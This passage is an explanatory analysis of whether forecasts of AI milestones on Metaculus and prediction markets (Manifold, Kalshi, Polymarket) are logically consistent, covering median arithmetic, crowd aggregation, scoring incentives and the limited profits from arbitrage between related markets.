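Despite the questions' names, a system could count as general without counting as weakly general. A machine that fools determined judges for two hours should also pass the easier conversation test, but the general question doesn't include Montezuma's Revenge or the SAT. A lab could build a system that meets all four requirements in the right-hand column without training it on the game. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail the SAT requirement even if it is excellent at mathematics.

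The general milestone could therefore happen first, so the two are not strictly nested, though most forecasters presumably expect the weaker one first.

### The reported contradiction

At the time of *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, the community prediction was April 14, 2026 for the weakly general system and January 26, 2031 for the general one, 57 months later. The community prediction for the time between weak AGI and superintelligence was only 25.8 months.

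The inconsistency was clearer in an earlier version of the puzzle. Forecasters then expected a weakly general system in 2027, the first general system in 2038, and superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. If the weakly general system counts as the first AGI, superintelligence would arrive in about 2028, a decade before general AI. Readers had already pointed out this inconsistency at least twice, but it remained in the forecasts.

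### Where the gap starts and ends

The third question may disagree with the others because it measures something else. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asks for the time until "the first superintelligent AI", which sounds like a much higher bar than the general question sets. Metaculus has used a definition of superintelligent AI that requires it to do any task humans could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, after at most seven days of learning. The tasks include playing professional sports, preparing food and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

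If the gap question uses this definition, the proposed explanation makes the forecasts less consistent. A machine that meets the definition can also hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car, so superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI, apart from any delay in testing and announcing a system. The gap to superintelligence should therefore be at least as long as the gap to general AI, but its median was less than half of the 57 months.

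The discrepancy could be partly explained if forecasters measured the gap from a different starting point. The gap question's title doesn't define "weak AGI", and the writer who reported the contradiction couldn't tell which definition the question used. Forecasters who pictured something more impressive than a system that passes the SAT and plays Montezuma's Revenge would start counting later, and starting about 31 months later would account for the whole discrepancy. There is no evidence that they did, and some may have started earlier because they thought existing chatbots were already weak AGI.

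### Why medians do not subtract

The more basic problem is the subtraction. A median date is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely, with these dates for the two milestones, in years from now:

| Future | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 11 | 1 |

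The median dates are nine years apart, but the median gap is one year. This person's forecasts are still coherent, because the median for weak AGI comes from future B and the median for strong AGI comes from future C. Subtracting one from the other compares two different futures.

With averages, the difference between the two dates equals the average gap. The average dates here are 4.33 and 11 years, and the average gap is 6.67 years. If Metaculus published average dates for the same group of forecasters, subtracting them would be a fair test. But averages are impractical for AGI dates because a small chance that a milestone takes centuries, or never happens, can dominate them.

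Forecasts of the gap are also spread so widely that the median is a poor summary of them. In November 2024, the community prediction for the question by casens had a median of 42.2 months. It gave a 25% chance that the gap would be less than about a year and a 25% chance that it would be nearly 12 years or more. The chance of a gap under a day was 2.1%, and the chance of one over 50 years was 10.7%.

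This makes even the 11-year discrepancy logically possible. Someone might think that superintelligence will follow weak AGI either within months, because AI systems rapidly improve themselves, or only after decades, because the remaining problems are very hard. If they consider the first possibility slightly more likely, their median gap is a few months, but their median date for general AI can still be many years after their median date for weak AGI. Probably few forecasters held such a sharply divided view, but the medians alone can't rule it out.

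### Testing the forecasts date by date

A valid test compares probabilities for the same date. For nested milestones,

P(weak AGI by date t) ≥ P(strong AGI by date t), for every t.

Equivalently, the weaker milestone must reach every level of probability no later than the stronger one. For example, its 25% date can't be later than the stronger milestone's 25% date, and the same applies to the 50% and 75% dates.

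A page that Metaculus published some time after mid-May 2026 makes this test possible, because it shows both questions at the same moment.

| Probability reached | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | September 23, 2026 | March 26, 2028 |
| 50% | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| 75% | November 1, 2029 | October 2036 |

The forecasts pass at all three levels, and on every date between September 23, 2026 and October 2036. The weaker milestone has at least a 25% chance from the start of that period, while the stronger one stays at or below 25% until March 2028. By then the weaker one has passed 50%, which the stronger one doesn't reach until November 2030. By that date the weaker one has passed 75%, which the stronger one doesn't reach until October 2036. The two probability curves could still cross later, if more people doubt that anyone will ever meet the Montezuma's Revenge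 requirement than doubt that anyone will meet the other requirements.

The median dates on this page are 38 months apart and the median gap is 28.1 months, so the old complaint still applies, though the discrepancy has shrunk from 31 months to ten. There is a valid test that includes the gap question too. If superintelligence arrives more than g months after date t, then either weak AGI arrived after t or the gap was longer than g. So

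P(superintelligence after t + g) ≤ P(weak AGI after t) + P(gap longer than g).

Suppose forecasters gave a 90% chance that weak AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance that superintelligence follows within two years. Superintelligence would then have at least an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. A median of 2031 for general AI would contradict this, because general AI should arrive no later than superintelligence.

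The real forecasts are far from that point. In 2026, the community gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive after November 1, 2029, and a 25% chance that the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence would be longer than 117 months. Together, these imply at least a 50% chance of superintelligence, and therefore of general AI, by August 2039. The community already gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036.

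In fact, one person could hold all three forecasts. Suppose this person considers the following four futures equally likely.

| Future | Weakly general | General | Superintelligent | Gap from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | August 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 | 5 months |
| Fast | July 2027 | June 2028 | January 2029 | 18 months |
| Slow | June 2029 | June 2032 | June 2034 | 60 months |
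| Very slow | January 2032 | January 2040 | January 2045 | 156 months |

These futures match the 25%, 50% and 75% points of all three forecasts. For example, exactly half of them have a gap of less than 28.1 months, and exactly half have general AI before November 8, 2030. They also reflect an unsurprising belief that if AI reaches the first milestone quickly, it will probably reach the others quickly too. Other points on the curves could still conflict, but the published figures don't contradict each other.

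Forecasts with consistent medians can also conflict at other percentiles. In October 2025, the page by casens listed a related question about the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent "oracle", presumably a system that only answers questions. Its median was 22.4 months, sensibly shorter than the 32.6 months for superintelligent AI. But the oracle didn't reach a 75% chance until 159 months, whereas superintelligent AI reached 75% at 142 months in the November 2024 forecast and at 117 months in the 2026 one. If its 75% point was between those values in October 2025, and if a superintelligent AI would also count as an oracle, the two forecasts were in the wrong order at the 75% level.

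### How coherent people produce an incoherent crowd

Even a clear violation would not show that any individual forecaster was inconsistent, because the Metaculus community prediction combines many people's answers, and combining them can create contradictions.

Suppose three people answer a group of questions about whether AGI will arrive before 2030, in the 2030s, or in 2040 or later (counting "never" as later).

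| | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040 or later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Cleo | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |

Each person's probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 150%. In the earlier example of three people who each favor a different lab, the medians add up to only 60%. The averages add up to 100% in both cases. Metaculus avoids this problem on questions that ask for a date. It combines everyone's distributions into one weighted distribution and displays its median, so the probabilities within each AGI question add up to 100%.

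Averages also fail when different people answer different questions. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with two events, p and q, and three judges who each skip one question.

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67% |
| q | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% |
| p and q | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% |

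Each judge is coherent, but the averages give p and q together a higher probability than q alone, because Bob, the only judge who thinks the combination is at all likely, never gave a probability for q. As Predd and colleagues point out, the average is always coherent if every judge is coherent and answers every question. An AI forecasting system that gives related questions to separate forecasters can produce incoherent forecasts in the same way.

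The AGI questions are open to this problem because so many people skip the third question, which asks about the gap. Even if all 357 people who forecast the gap had also forecast the date of general AI, they would make up less than a fifth of that question's forecasters. People who answer a question about superintelligence may well expect faster progress than the rest, which would shorten the forecast gap.

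The community prediction can also move when nobody changes their mind. In Metaculus's example of a withdrawal, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the community prediction falls from 60% to 50% when Bailey withdraws. If Bailey had withdrawn from only one of two logically connected questions, community predictions that had been consistent could have come to contradict each other.

### Old forecasts

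People also forget to update their forecasts. A forecaster who reads about a new AI model may revise the date for general AI but not their forecast on the gap question, perhaps because they made it years ago. Metaculus has two ways of limiting the influence of old forecasts, but neither works well for questions like this one.

The first is automatic withdrawal, which by default removes a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster confirms or changes it. The question by casens opened on December 30, 2021 and closes on January 1, 2150, so 10% of its lifetime is almost 13 years. Under that default, a forecast from 2022 could remain in place until the mid-2030s.

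Metaculus also gives newer forecasts more weight. It numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. With 357 forecasts, about the newest 25 have half the total weight, and with 1,900, about the newest 60 do. The community prediction therefore represents far fewer people than the total number of forecasters.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on their age. Between October 2025 and the 2026 page, the number of people who had answered the gap question rose from 332 to 357. If nobody else revised their answer in that time, the "newest 25" included everyone who had joined since October. On a busier question, the newest 60 forecasts might all come from the past few weeks. Two community predictions on the same page can therefore reflect opinions from quite different times.

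### When medians keep nested milestones in order

If the same people answer both questions, their answers are weighted equally, and each person gives the looser milestone at least as high a probability as the stricter one, the median probabilities will be in the same order.

Suppose every forecaster gives the looser milestone at least as high a probability as the stricter one, and the median for the stricter milestone is 30%. At least half of the forecasters then give the stricter milestone 30% or more. They give the looser one at least 30% too, so its median can't be below 30%. The average for the looser milestone also can't be below the average for the stricter one.

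Unequal weights can put the crowd's forecasts in the wrong order even when every forecaster has them in the right order. Suppose Dana gives the stricter milestone 60% and the looser one 70%, while Eli gives them 10% and 20%. Dana has just updated the stricter forecast, so it has more weight than Eli's, and with only two forecasters the weighted median is Dana's 60%. Eli has just updated the looser forecast, so that median is Eli's 20%. The crowd therefore gives the stricter milestone three times the probability of the looser one.

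A reversed pair of community predictions is therefore strong evidence that some individuals are inconsistent only if the same people answered both questions at about the same time. Metaculus can make both conditions more likely by grouping related questions on one page, where forecasters can see their answers side by side, but the three AGI questions have separate pages.

### No points for removing a contradiction

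Metaculus users have no shares to trade, so they can't profit from contradictory forecasts as traders on a prediction market sometimes can. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, every score starts from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome of a single question. The Baseline score compares this with a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely, and the Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question. Neither score has a term for consistency between questions.

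Consistency still brings an indirect reward, because repairing an incoherent pair of forecasts improves the total logarithmic score whatever happens. But the guaranteed improvement is small. For nested milestones at 30% and 20%, it is 0.0135, or about 2 points on the Baseline scale across both questions. Forecasting 80% instead of 70% on a single question that resolves Yes adds 20 points. A forecaster with a spare hour would usually gain more by reading the news than by looking for contradictions.

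A distant closing date reduces even this reward. Metaculus averages a score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts zero for any time after an early resolution. This stops people from gaming questions that can only resolve Yes early. If the gap question resolved at the end of 2031, only ten of its 128 years would contribute to the score. The best possible Baseline score on a question of this type is 183 points, but a forecaster who held that score for all ten years would receive about 14.

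Metaculus acknowledges that users can get decent scores by copying the community prediction, which is usually better than most individual forecasts, so it hides the prediction at the start of many tournament questions. If the community predictions on two questions contradict each other, a user who copies both will have contradictory forecasts too. In tournaments, Metaculus also sometimes gives less weight to closely correlated questions, especially those in groups. This is reasonable, because otherwise one lucky guess would count several times, but it reduces the reward for careful work on related forecasts.

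These incentives help explain why the contradiction could persist even though several people had noticed it. Someone who noticed it could correct their own forecasts and leave a comment, but they had little influence on the community prediction and nothing to gain from persuading others.

### Where the forecasts stand now

The question about general AI is still open. At some point after November 10, 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* was April 15, 2030, almost seven months earlier than the estimate on the page from earlier in the year. Combining this date with the older figures for the other two questions could create a discrepancy that never existed on any one day, or hide one that did.

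The weakly general question was also still open on the 2026 page, so two of its earlier median dates have passed without the event. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, and the one in the reported contradiction was April 2026. These misses are weak evidence against the forecasters, because well-calibrated median dates should pass without the event half the time, and the two forecasts were nearly the same prediction.

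Since then, the weak date has hardly moved. It was October 2, 2027 in November 2024, September 27, 2027 in October 2025 and September 3, 2027 on the 2026 page. If forecasters had learned nothing else, the date should have drifted later, because each month without a weakly general system rules out some of the earlier possibilities. It held steady, so they must have taken other news, on balance, as a sign of faster progress.

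### How far to trust the dates

Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus analyzed the site's record on AI. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average. They published it partly to answer a claim, based on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions, that the forecasts were close to chance.

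They also found that a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. So the score is compatible with good calibration, but it doesn't show much foresight. Metaculus reports a community score of 0.108 for all its questions that resolved in 2021. AI questions may be harder, as Mühlbacher and colleagues suspect.

The record is better on questions that ask for a number or a date. These are usually scored by treating "will the answer be below this?" as a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and averaging the Brier scores. On 88 such questions, the community scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range. But the community's forecasts, though often roughly right, were too confident. In an earlier count, only 2 of 16 resolved numeric questions about AI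 had an answer between the community's 25% and 75% points, where about half should have been. If the questions were independent, this would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

An inconsistency usually adds little error compared with ordinary forecasting error. A reversed pair at 30% and 20% guarantees only 0.005 of extra total squared error, or 0.0025 per question, which is about 1% of the community's Brier score on AI. A contradiction is more useful as a hint about which forecasts have had too little attention. The gap question is the weakest of the three here, with the fewest forecasters and an unclear starting point. Its 28-month forecast probably deserves little weight, but it gives little reason to distrust the date for general AI, which comes from a clearer question with five times as many forecasters.

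There are better reasons for caution about that date. The middle half of the 2026 forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, and the record on numeric questions suggests even this range may be too narrow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. It also reports that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That shift of about 37 years is much larger than either discrepancy readers complained about (roughly ten years in the earlier case and 31 months in the later one).

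## Prediction markets: Manifold's AI prices and the record of arbitrage

A Metaculus user who notices that two forecasts contradict each other has little to gain from it. On a prediction market, the same person could trade against both prices, which would lock in a profit and help make the prices consistent again. Related prices should therefore stay consistent wherever this trading (arbitrage) is profitable. Arbitrage on AI milestones often earns very little, because the price gaps are small and the deadlines are years away.

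### How Manifold sets a price

Traders on Manifold don't have to find someone to take the other side of a bet. Each yes-or-no question has a pool of Yes and No shares, and an automated market maker sells shares from it. In the simplest version, a pool with y Yes shares and n No shares gives

price of Yes = n / (n + y),

and every trade must leave the product y × n unchanged.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares, so the price is 50%, and a trader spends 100 mana on Yes. The market maker converts the mana into 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, since one of each always pays 1 mana in total. It adds them to the pool, then gives the trader Yes shares until the number of Yes shares in the pool times the number of No shares is again 1,000,000. The trader gets about 191 shares at an average price of 52%, and the probability rises to about 55%. Manifold's formula also includes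 a weight that lets a question open at other odds, and traders can leave offers open at a fixed price.

A question's price moves only when someone trades on it, so buying Yes on "AGI before 2032" doesn't change the price of "AGI before 2033" unless the two are linked.

In a multiple-choice market with linked answers, the software adjusts all the probabilities with every trade so that they add up to 100%. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* works this way. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and the market divides the possible best scores for 2026 into eight bands. On May 9, 2026, the band from 80% to 90% stood at 12% and the band above it at 4%, so traders gave a score of at least 80% a 16% chance. Adding the 27% for the band from 70% to 80% gives 43% for a score of at least 70%. The probability can't fall as the threshold is lowered,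 because each lower threshold includes another band.

Each independent answer has its own price, and only trading keeps the prices consistent with one another. This format suits questions that can have several right answers. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, for example, a result of 11 hours would make "more than 6 hours", "more than 8 hours" and "more than 10 hours" all resolve Yes.

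### AGI by successive years

One Manifold user opened a market for each year from 2024 to 2048 on whether AGI would arrive before that year. The markets all define AGI as an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and they resolve Yes if someone creates and publicly announces such a system before the deadline. They are a good test of consistency because their only stated difference is the deadline.

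The table shows 2025 prices from three Manifold markets: *Will we get AGI before 2030?* (April 9), *Will we get AGI before 2032?* (April 13), and *Will we get AGI before 2036?* (June 7).

| AGI before | April 9 | April 13 | June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| 2032 | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| 2033 | 69% | 68% | 72% |
| 2034 | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| 2038 | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| 2039 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
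| 2040 | 80% | 80% | 79% |

On April 13, two of the 22 pairs of neighboring deadlines were in the wrong order. AGI before 2032 was priced one percentage point higher than AGI before 2033, and AGI before 2038 one point higher than AGI before 2039. Rounding can't have created these violations, because a price displayed as 69% is at least 68.5% and one displayed as 68% is below that.

The reversals are also tiny. For the 2032 and 2033 markets, the arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues is about 0.0001, a hundredth of their threshold for a failed check. This reversal seems to have come from trading in only one of the two markets. On April 3, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, the prices were 64% for 2032 and 69% for 2033. Over the next six days, traders pushed the 2032 price up by five points and left the 2033 price unchanged. Both reversals had disappeared by June 7.

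Trading against this reversal would have earned almost nothing. Suppose each market had a pool that would hold 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares at even odds. Someone who bought Yes on 2033 and No on 2032 until the two prices were equal would have spent about 25 mana to lock in a profit of about 0.12 mana, and might have had to wait until January 2032 to collect it.

The same prices also follow the odd but coherent pattern of Kalshi's prices for an AGI announcement by successive dates. On April 13, the prices were 32% for AGI before 2028, 56% before 2029 and 61% before 2030. They imply that, if AGI has not arrived by the start of the year, it has a 35% chance of arriving during 2028 but only an 11% chance during 2029.

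The same pages list prices for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which presumably can't arrive before AGI does. ASI was priced below AGI for every year on all three dates. On April 13, for example, ASI before 2030 was at 24% and AGI before 2030 was at 61%. The ASI price had risen from 16% four days earlier, while the AGI price had not changed.

By spring 2026 the AGI prices had fallen by about half. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29% on April 18, and its market on AGI before 2028 was at 15% on May 9. Some of this fall may be due to a moderator's November 2025 change to how the markets would resolve.

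Another set of deadlines, with independent answers under a more exact definition, shows no violation. For Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, an AI system has to score above 95% on a composite of ten cognitive abilities and be available to customers. (GPT-5 scored 58%.) The prices on October 30 and on December 14, 2025, as Manifold listed them, were:

| AGI released before | October 30 | December 14 |
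|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |

The market's title could easily mislead a checker, because it refers to release "by" each year and the creator uses "by" to mean "before". When a trader asked whether a release in July 2027 would count for 2027, the creator said it would not. Someone who read "by" as "by the end of" would compare each price with the wrong year in another market and might report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

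### One lab's announcement against any lab's

On March 10, 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave OpenAI a 12% chance of officially announcing before 2027 that it had achieved AGI. Anthropic and xAI were each at 11%, and Google DeepMind was at 10%. Each lab's own definition of AGI applies, so the market can resolve without anyone deciding whether the announcement is true.

The market has no "any lab" answer to check these four prices against. The prices imply that the chance of at least one of the four labs making an announcement is between 12% (the highest single price) and 44% (their sum).

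Kalshi has real-money contracts on an OpenAI announcement before 2028 and on an announcement by any company before April 2028. Solflare showed the first at 26% on April 3, 2026. The second had stood at 51% six days earlier. These prices are consistent, because the contract that is easier to satisfy has the higher price. Although they were recorded on different dates, a 25-point gap would be hard to reverse in six days.

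A false contradiction is easier to find here. Manifold's market for AGI before 2030 stood at 61% in April 2025, and a commenter there quoted a Kalshi price of 65% for OpenAI announcing AGI by the same deadline. These prices can be consistent because OpenAI could announce AGI without convincing Manifold's moderators that it had built it, which can make the announcement more likely than AGI itself. The comment also has no clear date, so the two prices may be many months apart.

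### Benchmark thresholds

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. The Manifold market on the best such result of 2026 had 18 thresholds. On February 1, 2026, prices ranged from 98% for more than 6 hours down to 5% for more than 50 hours, and no higher threshold was priced above a lower one. People seem to keep thresholds in order easily when they see them in one list, as in the laboratory experiment about a runner's mile times.

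The distribution implied by these prices is less convincing. It gives a 26% chance of a best result between 18 and 22 hours, but 12% for the eight hours from 22 to 30. The list has a threshold for every hour in the narrower range and one inside the wider range, so traders may have tended towards giving each interval between thresholds a similar probability, as people do in experiments. Or the creator may have put more thresholds where the result seemed most likely to fall.

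Three weeks later, on February 22, a different market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, had "more than 10 hours" at 98.8% and "more than 20 hours" at 90%. These prices are also in order. A careless checker could compare the 90% for 20 hours with the older market's 71% for 16 hours and find an apparent reversal of 19 points. But the older market had 20 hours at 53%, so traders probably learned something between the two dates.

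Most people would expect an AI to be more likely to reach a given score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 than on the harder Tier 4, though logic doesn't require it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and a separate set of 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. On June 16, 2026, Manifold priced a score of at least 80% during 2026 at 99% for Tiers 1–3 and 98.9% for Tier 4, so the prices were in the expected order, but only 0.1 percentage points apart.

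Prices the other way round would not have been a violation, because the two sets have no problems in common and a system could do better on the harder one. Luck also matters more in a small set. Excluding the problems that Epoch AI has published, a score of 80% requires solving at least 33 of 41 problems in Tier 4 and 228 of 285 in Tiers 1–3. An AI with a 78% chance of solving any given problem in either set would reach the Tier 4 target roughly 40% of the time and the Tiers 1–3 target less than 25% of the time.

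Changes to FrontierMath make comparisons harder still. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Under its rules, the market with linked bands will use an updated version if the difficulty is comparable. Another Manifold question, about reaching 80%, counts only the original benchmark, without any problems added later. Two questions about "80% on FrontierMath" could therefore have different answers for the same AI system.

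The only clean violations in all these families are the two one-point reversals in April 2025. This is a small sample of prices from a few dates, so it could have missed brief or larger violations.

### Searching Polymarket for contradictions

Related questions are harder to find when nobody has listed them together. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) searched for them among the 17,218 Polymarket questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, far too many to compare every pair by hand.

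Saguillo and colleagues first sorted the questions into seven topics, such as politics, sports and technology. They used a text-embedding model to turn each question and topic name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and assigned each question to the topic with the closest list. In a random sample of 100 questions, 92% of the assignments were correct, though the method sometimes put weather questions under "Twitter". They then compared only markets with the same topic and end date.

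For each pair of markets, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model list every combination of answers that could occur together. If one market has three possible answers and the other has two, there are six combinations when the markets are unrelated. A shorter list means that some answer in one market rules out an answer in the other. The model did poorly on long lists, so they kept only the four most traded answers in each market and merged the rest into one.

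Almost all the related markets were about the US election of November 2024. Of 46,360 pairs in that group, the model marked 1,576 as dependent. A program that checked these pairs against the formal definition cut them to 374, and a manual check left 13. Many of the rejected pairs were only loosely connected, such as the winner of one swing state and the winner of the presidency. Others were errors by the model, such as mixing up the popular vote and the electoral college.

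A search like this would have missed most of the AI families. It compares only markets with the same end date, so it skips every set of markets on the same question with different deadlines. It also requires a group of answers in one market to come true exactly when a group in the other does. "At least 90%" implies "at least 80%" but not the reverse, so that pair would not qualify. The 13 pairs therefore show that Polymarket rarely had two descriptions of one event, but they don't measure how often it had nested ones.

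The language model was also small, with 32 billion parameters. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and some already trade. One of Manifold's AI markets has a comment from an account that describes itself as three agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A few agents that searched constantly for related questions might remove most of the easy contradictions.

### How much traders made

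Saguillo and colleagues distinguish rebalancing arbitrage, which exploits prices within one market that don't add up to a dollar, from combinatorial arbitrage, which exploits contradictory prices in two related markets. They estimate that traders made about $40 million in total over the year.

| Type of arbitrage | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on a single question | $10.6 million |
| All the answers in one market | $29.0 million |
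| Two related markets | $0.1 million |

The most successful account made about $2 million from roughly 4,000 transactions. Contradictions between markets, the kind that matter most for AI milestones listed on separate pages, yielded only about $95,000.

The larger figures are probably much too high. To estimate profits, Saguillo and colleagues grouped each user's trades over about an hour. Suppose someone buys Yes at 40 cents, good news lifts the price to 55 cents, and half an hour later they buy No at 45 cents to lock in their gain. They have paid 85 cents for a guaranteed dollar, so the method would count 15 cents of arbitrage. But the prices were consistent the whole time, and the trader risked a loss for half an hour.

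Their count of opportunities, as distinct from profits, has a similar weakness. When a share had not traded for about two and a half hours, they set its price to zero, so shares in an inactive market could wrongly appear underpriced. This may be why every opportunity they found within a single question involved buying both sides for less than a dollar, typically about 60 cents.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter rules. They counted a profit only if they could see the trader complete the arbitrage, either by assembling a full set of shares within ten minutes or by using a conversion tool within seconds of buying. For markets that resolved in the same year, they found $291,424 in profit. They left out trades in Yes and No on a single question because Polymarket combines both sides into one list of offers,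 so a gap between them should hardly ever occur. When they rebuilt these lists from a week of data in May 2026, they found 20 isolated mismatches in more than 308 million messages and attributed them to faults in the data feed.

Their figure is about 1% of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues estimate for the same kind of market. It could be too low, since it would exclude a trader who took 20 minutes to assemble a set. Even so, the gap between the two estimates is too wide to justify quoting the $40 million as the cost of incoherent prices.

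### When traders can collect at once

Polymarket's conversion tool shows how much the wait for payment matters. Suppose three labs compete to have the best AI model at the end of the year, and exactly one will win. A trader who owns one No share on each of labs A and B will receive $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins. Those two shares are equivalent to $1 in cash and a Yes share in C, and the tool lets the trader exchange them for that immediately.

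Suppose the three Yes prices are 45, 40 and 20 cents, which add up to $1.05. The No shares cost 55, 60 and 80 cents, or $1.95 in total, and two of the three must pay out. A trader can buy all three No shares, exchange them for $2 and use the money again within seconds. If the Yes prices added up to only 95 cents, the trader could buy all three Yes shares and be sure of a dollar, but would have to wait until the end of the year for it because Polymarket has no tool for exchanging them.

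Across their whole dataset, Gebele and colleagues attribute $1.086 million of profit to the conversion tool and only $32,283 to sets that traders would hold until the market settled. In hours they sampled in April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction that the tool doesn't cover and 36 in the direction that it does. It makes sense that traders correct the errors that pay immediately, though other differences between the two directions may contribute to the gap.

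Competition has also reduced the median profit per conversion, which was about a dollar until July 2024 and about eight cents by early 2026.

### Nested bets on basketball games

The closest real-money test of nested milestones comes from basketball. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded Polymarket's prices for 173 games in February and March 2026. One market was on whether a team would win, and another was on whether it would win by more than a certain margin, an outcome strictly nested in the first.

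Cheng and colleagues searched 8.59 million market states, or moments when at least one of the two prices had changed, for chances to buy Yes on the win and No on the margin for less than a dollar in total. They found 523 such episodes, and 290 remained after excluding the 233 that came after the game had ended, when the remaining offers were out of date and nobody could really trade on them.

The median return on these was 1.01%, and the median episode during a game lasted 16 seconds. Most came in the closing minutes, when one basket can change the odds sharply and one market adjusts before the other. Prices were out of order only 0.18% of the time during games and 0.003% of the time before them. Cheng and colleagues checked prices about every four or five seconds, so they would have missed some very short episodes.

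A trader who put up to $100 into every episode would have made $559.59 in total, an average of less than two dollars per episode. In 77% of the episodes, too few shares were on offer to spend the full $100, and the average trade in those episodes was under 15 shares.

These results suggest that traders quickly correct contradictory nested prices when the questions are popular and settle within hours. They are weaker evidence about AI milestones, which have fewer traders and much later deadlines, and where sudden events rarely make two prices inconsistent. Prices on an AI ladder will probably become inconsistent more gradually than those in a basketball market and stay inconsistent for longer.

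### Why contradictions survive

Thin trading is the most general reason these gaps persist. A displayed gap of three cents may apply to only a few dozen shares, and a trader's own purchases will close it. The trader also has to make two separate trades, and if someone else takes the second offer first, the trader is left with an ordinary bet on AGI. Where a market charges fees, half a cent per share on each side removes all the profit from a one-cent gap. But Polymarket charged no trading fees on the basketball games, so fees can't explain the contradictions there.

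For distant milestones, the wait for a payout is probably a bigger obstacle. Suppose that in January 2027 a market prices AGI before 2035 at 70% and AGI before 2036 at 67%. A trader can buy No on the earlier deadline for 30 cents and Yes on the later one for 67, so the pair costs 97 cents and pays at least a dollar. If AGI has not arrived by January 2035, the No share pays then, so the guaranteed profit is 3 cents on 97 over eight years, or slightly under 0.4% a year.

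A savings account that paid 3% a year would turn the same 97 cents into $1.23 over the full eight years. The two prices would have to be out of order by about 21 cents for the trade to match that. The pair pays sooner if AGI comes sooner, but it would beat the savings account only if AGI came within about a year. Both shares pay if AGI arrives during 2035. A trader who gives that a 4% chance expects four cents more, but the expected return is still less than 1% a year.

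An exchange can reduce this obstacle by returning early the money a trader is certain to get back. Gebele and colleagues report that Kalshi does this for some groups of mutually exclusive contracts and some "directional" ones, which presumably include certain ladders. If the pair above qualified, the exchange would not hold the trader's guaranteed dollar for eight years. Whether a contradiction is worth correcting can therefore depend as much on the exchange's rules as on the size of the price gap.

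Manifold's users bet play money, but they still compare each trade with other bets, if not with a savings account. A 1% return over seven years is a poor use of mana that could double next week on a question about a model release. Some people enjoy correcting prices anyway. One trader bought 10 mana of No on AGI before 2029 and gave "Arb" as the only explanation.

The profit is also certain only if both markets settle consistently. In the example above, the trader loses the whole 97 cents if the earlier market resolves Yes and the later one resolves No. A 3% chance of that would wipe out the expected profit. This risk matters because AGI questions leave a lot to judgment. After the creator of Manifold's yearly AGI markets deleted their account, traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* were asked whether the markets should copy one based on a Turing test. Since November 2025, the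 markets have instead followed Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which describes its definition as "a work in progress". If that market resolves No for a year and every year before it, so does the yearly market. If it resolves Yes, the moderators will look at the details before deciding.

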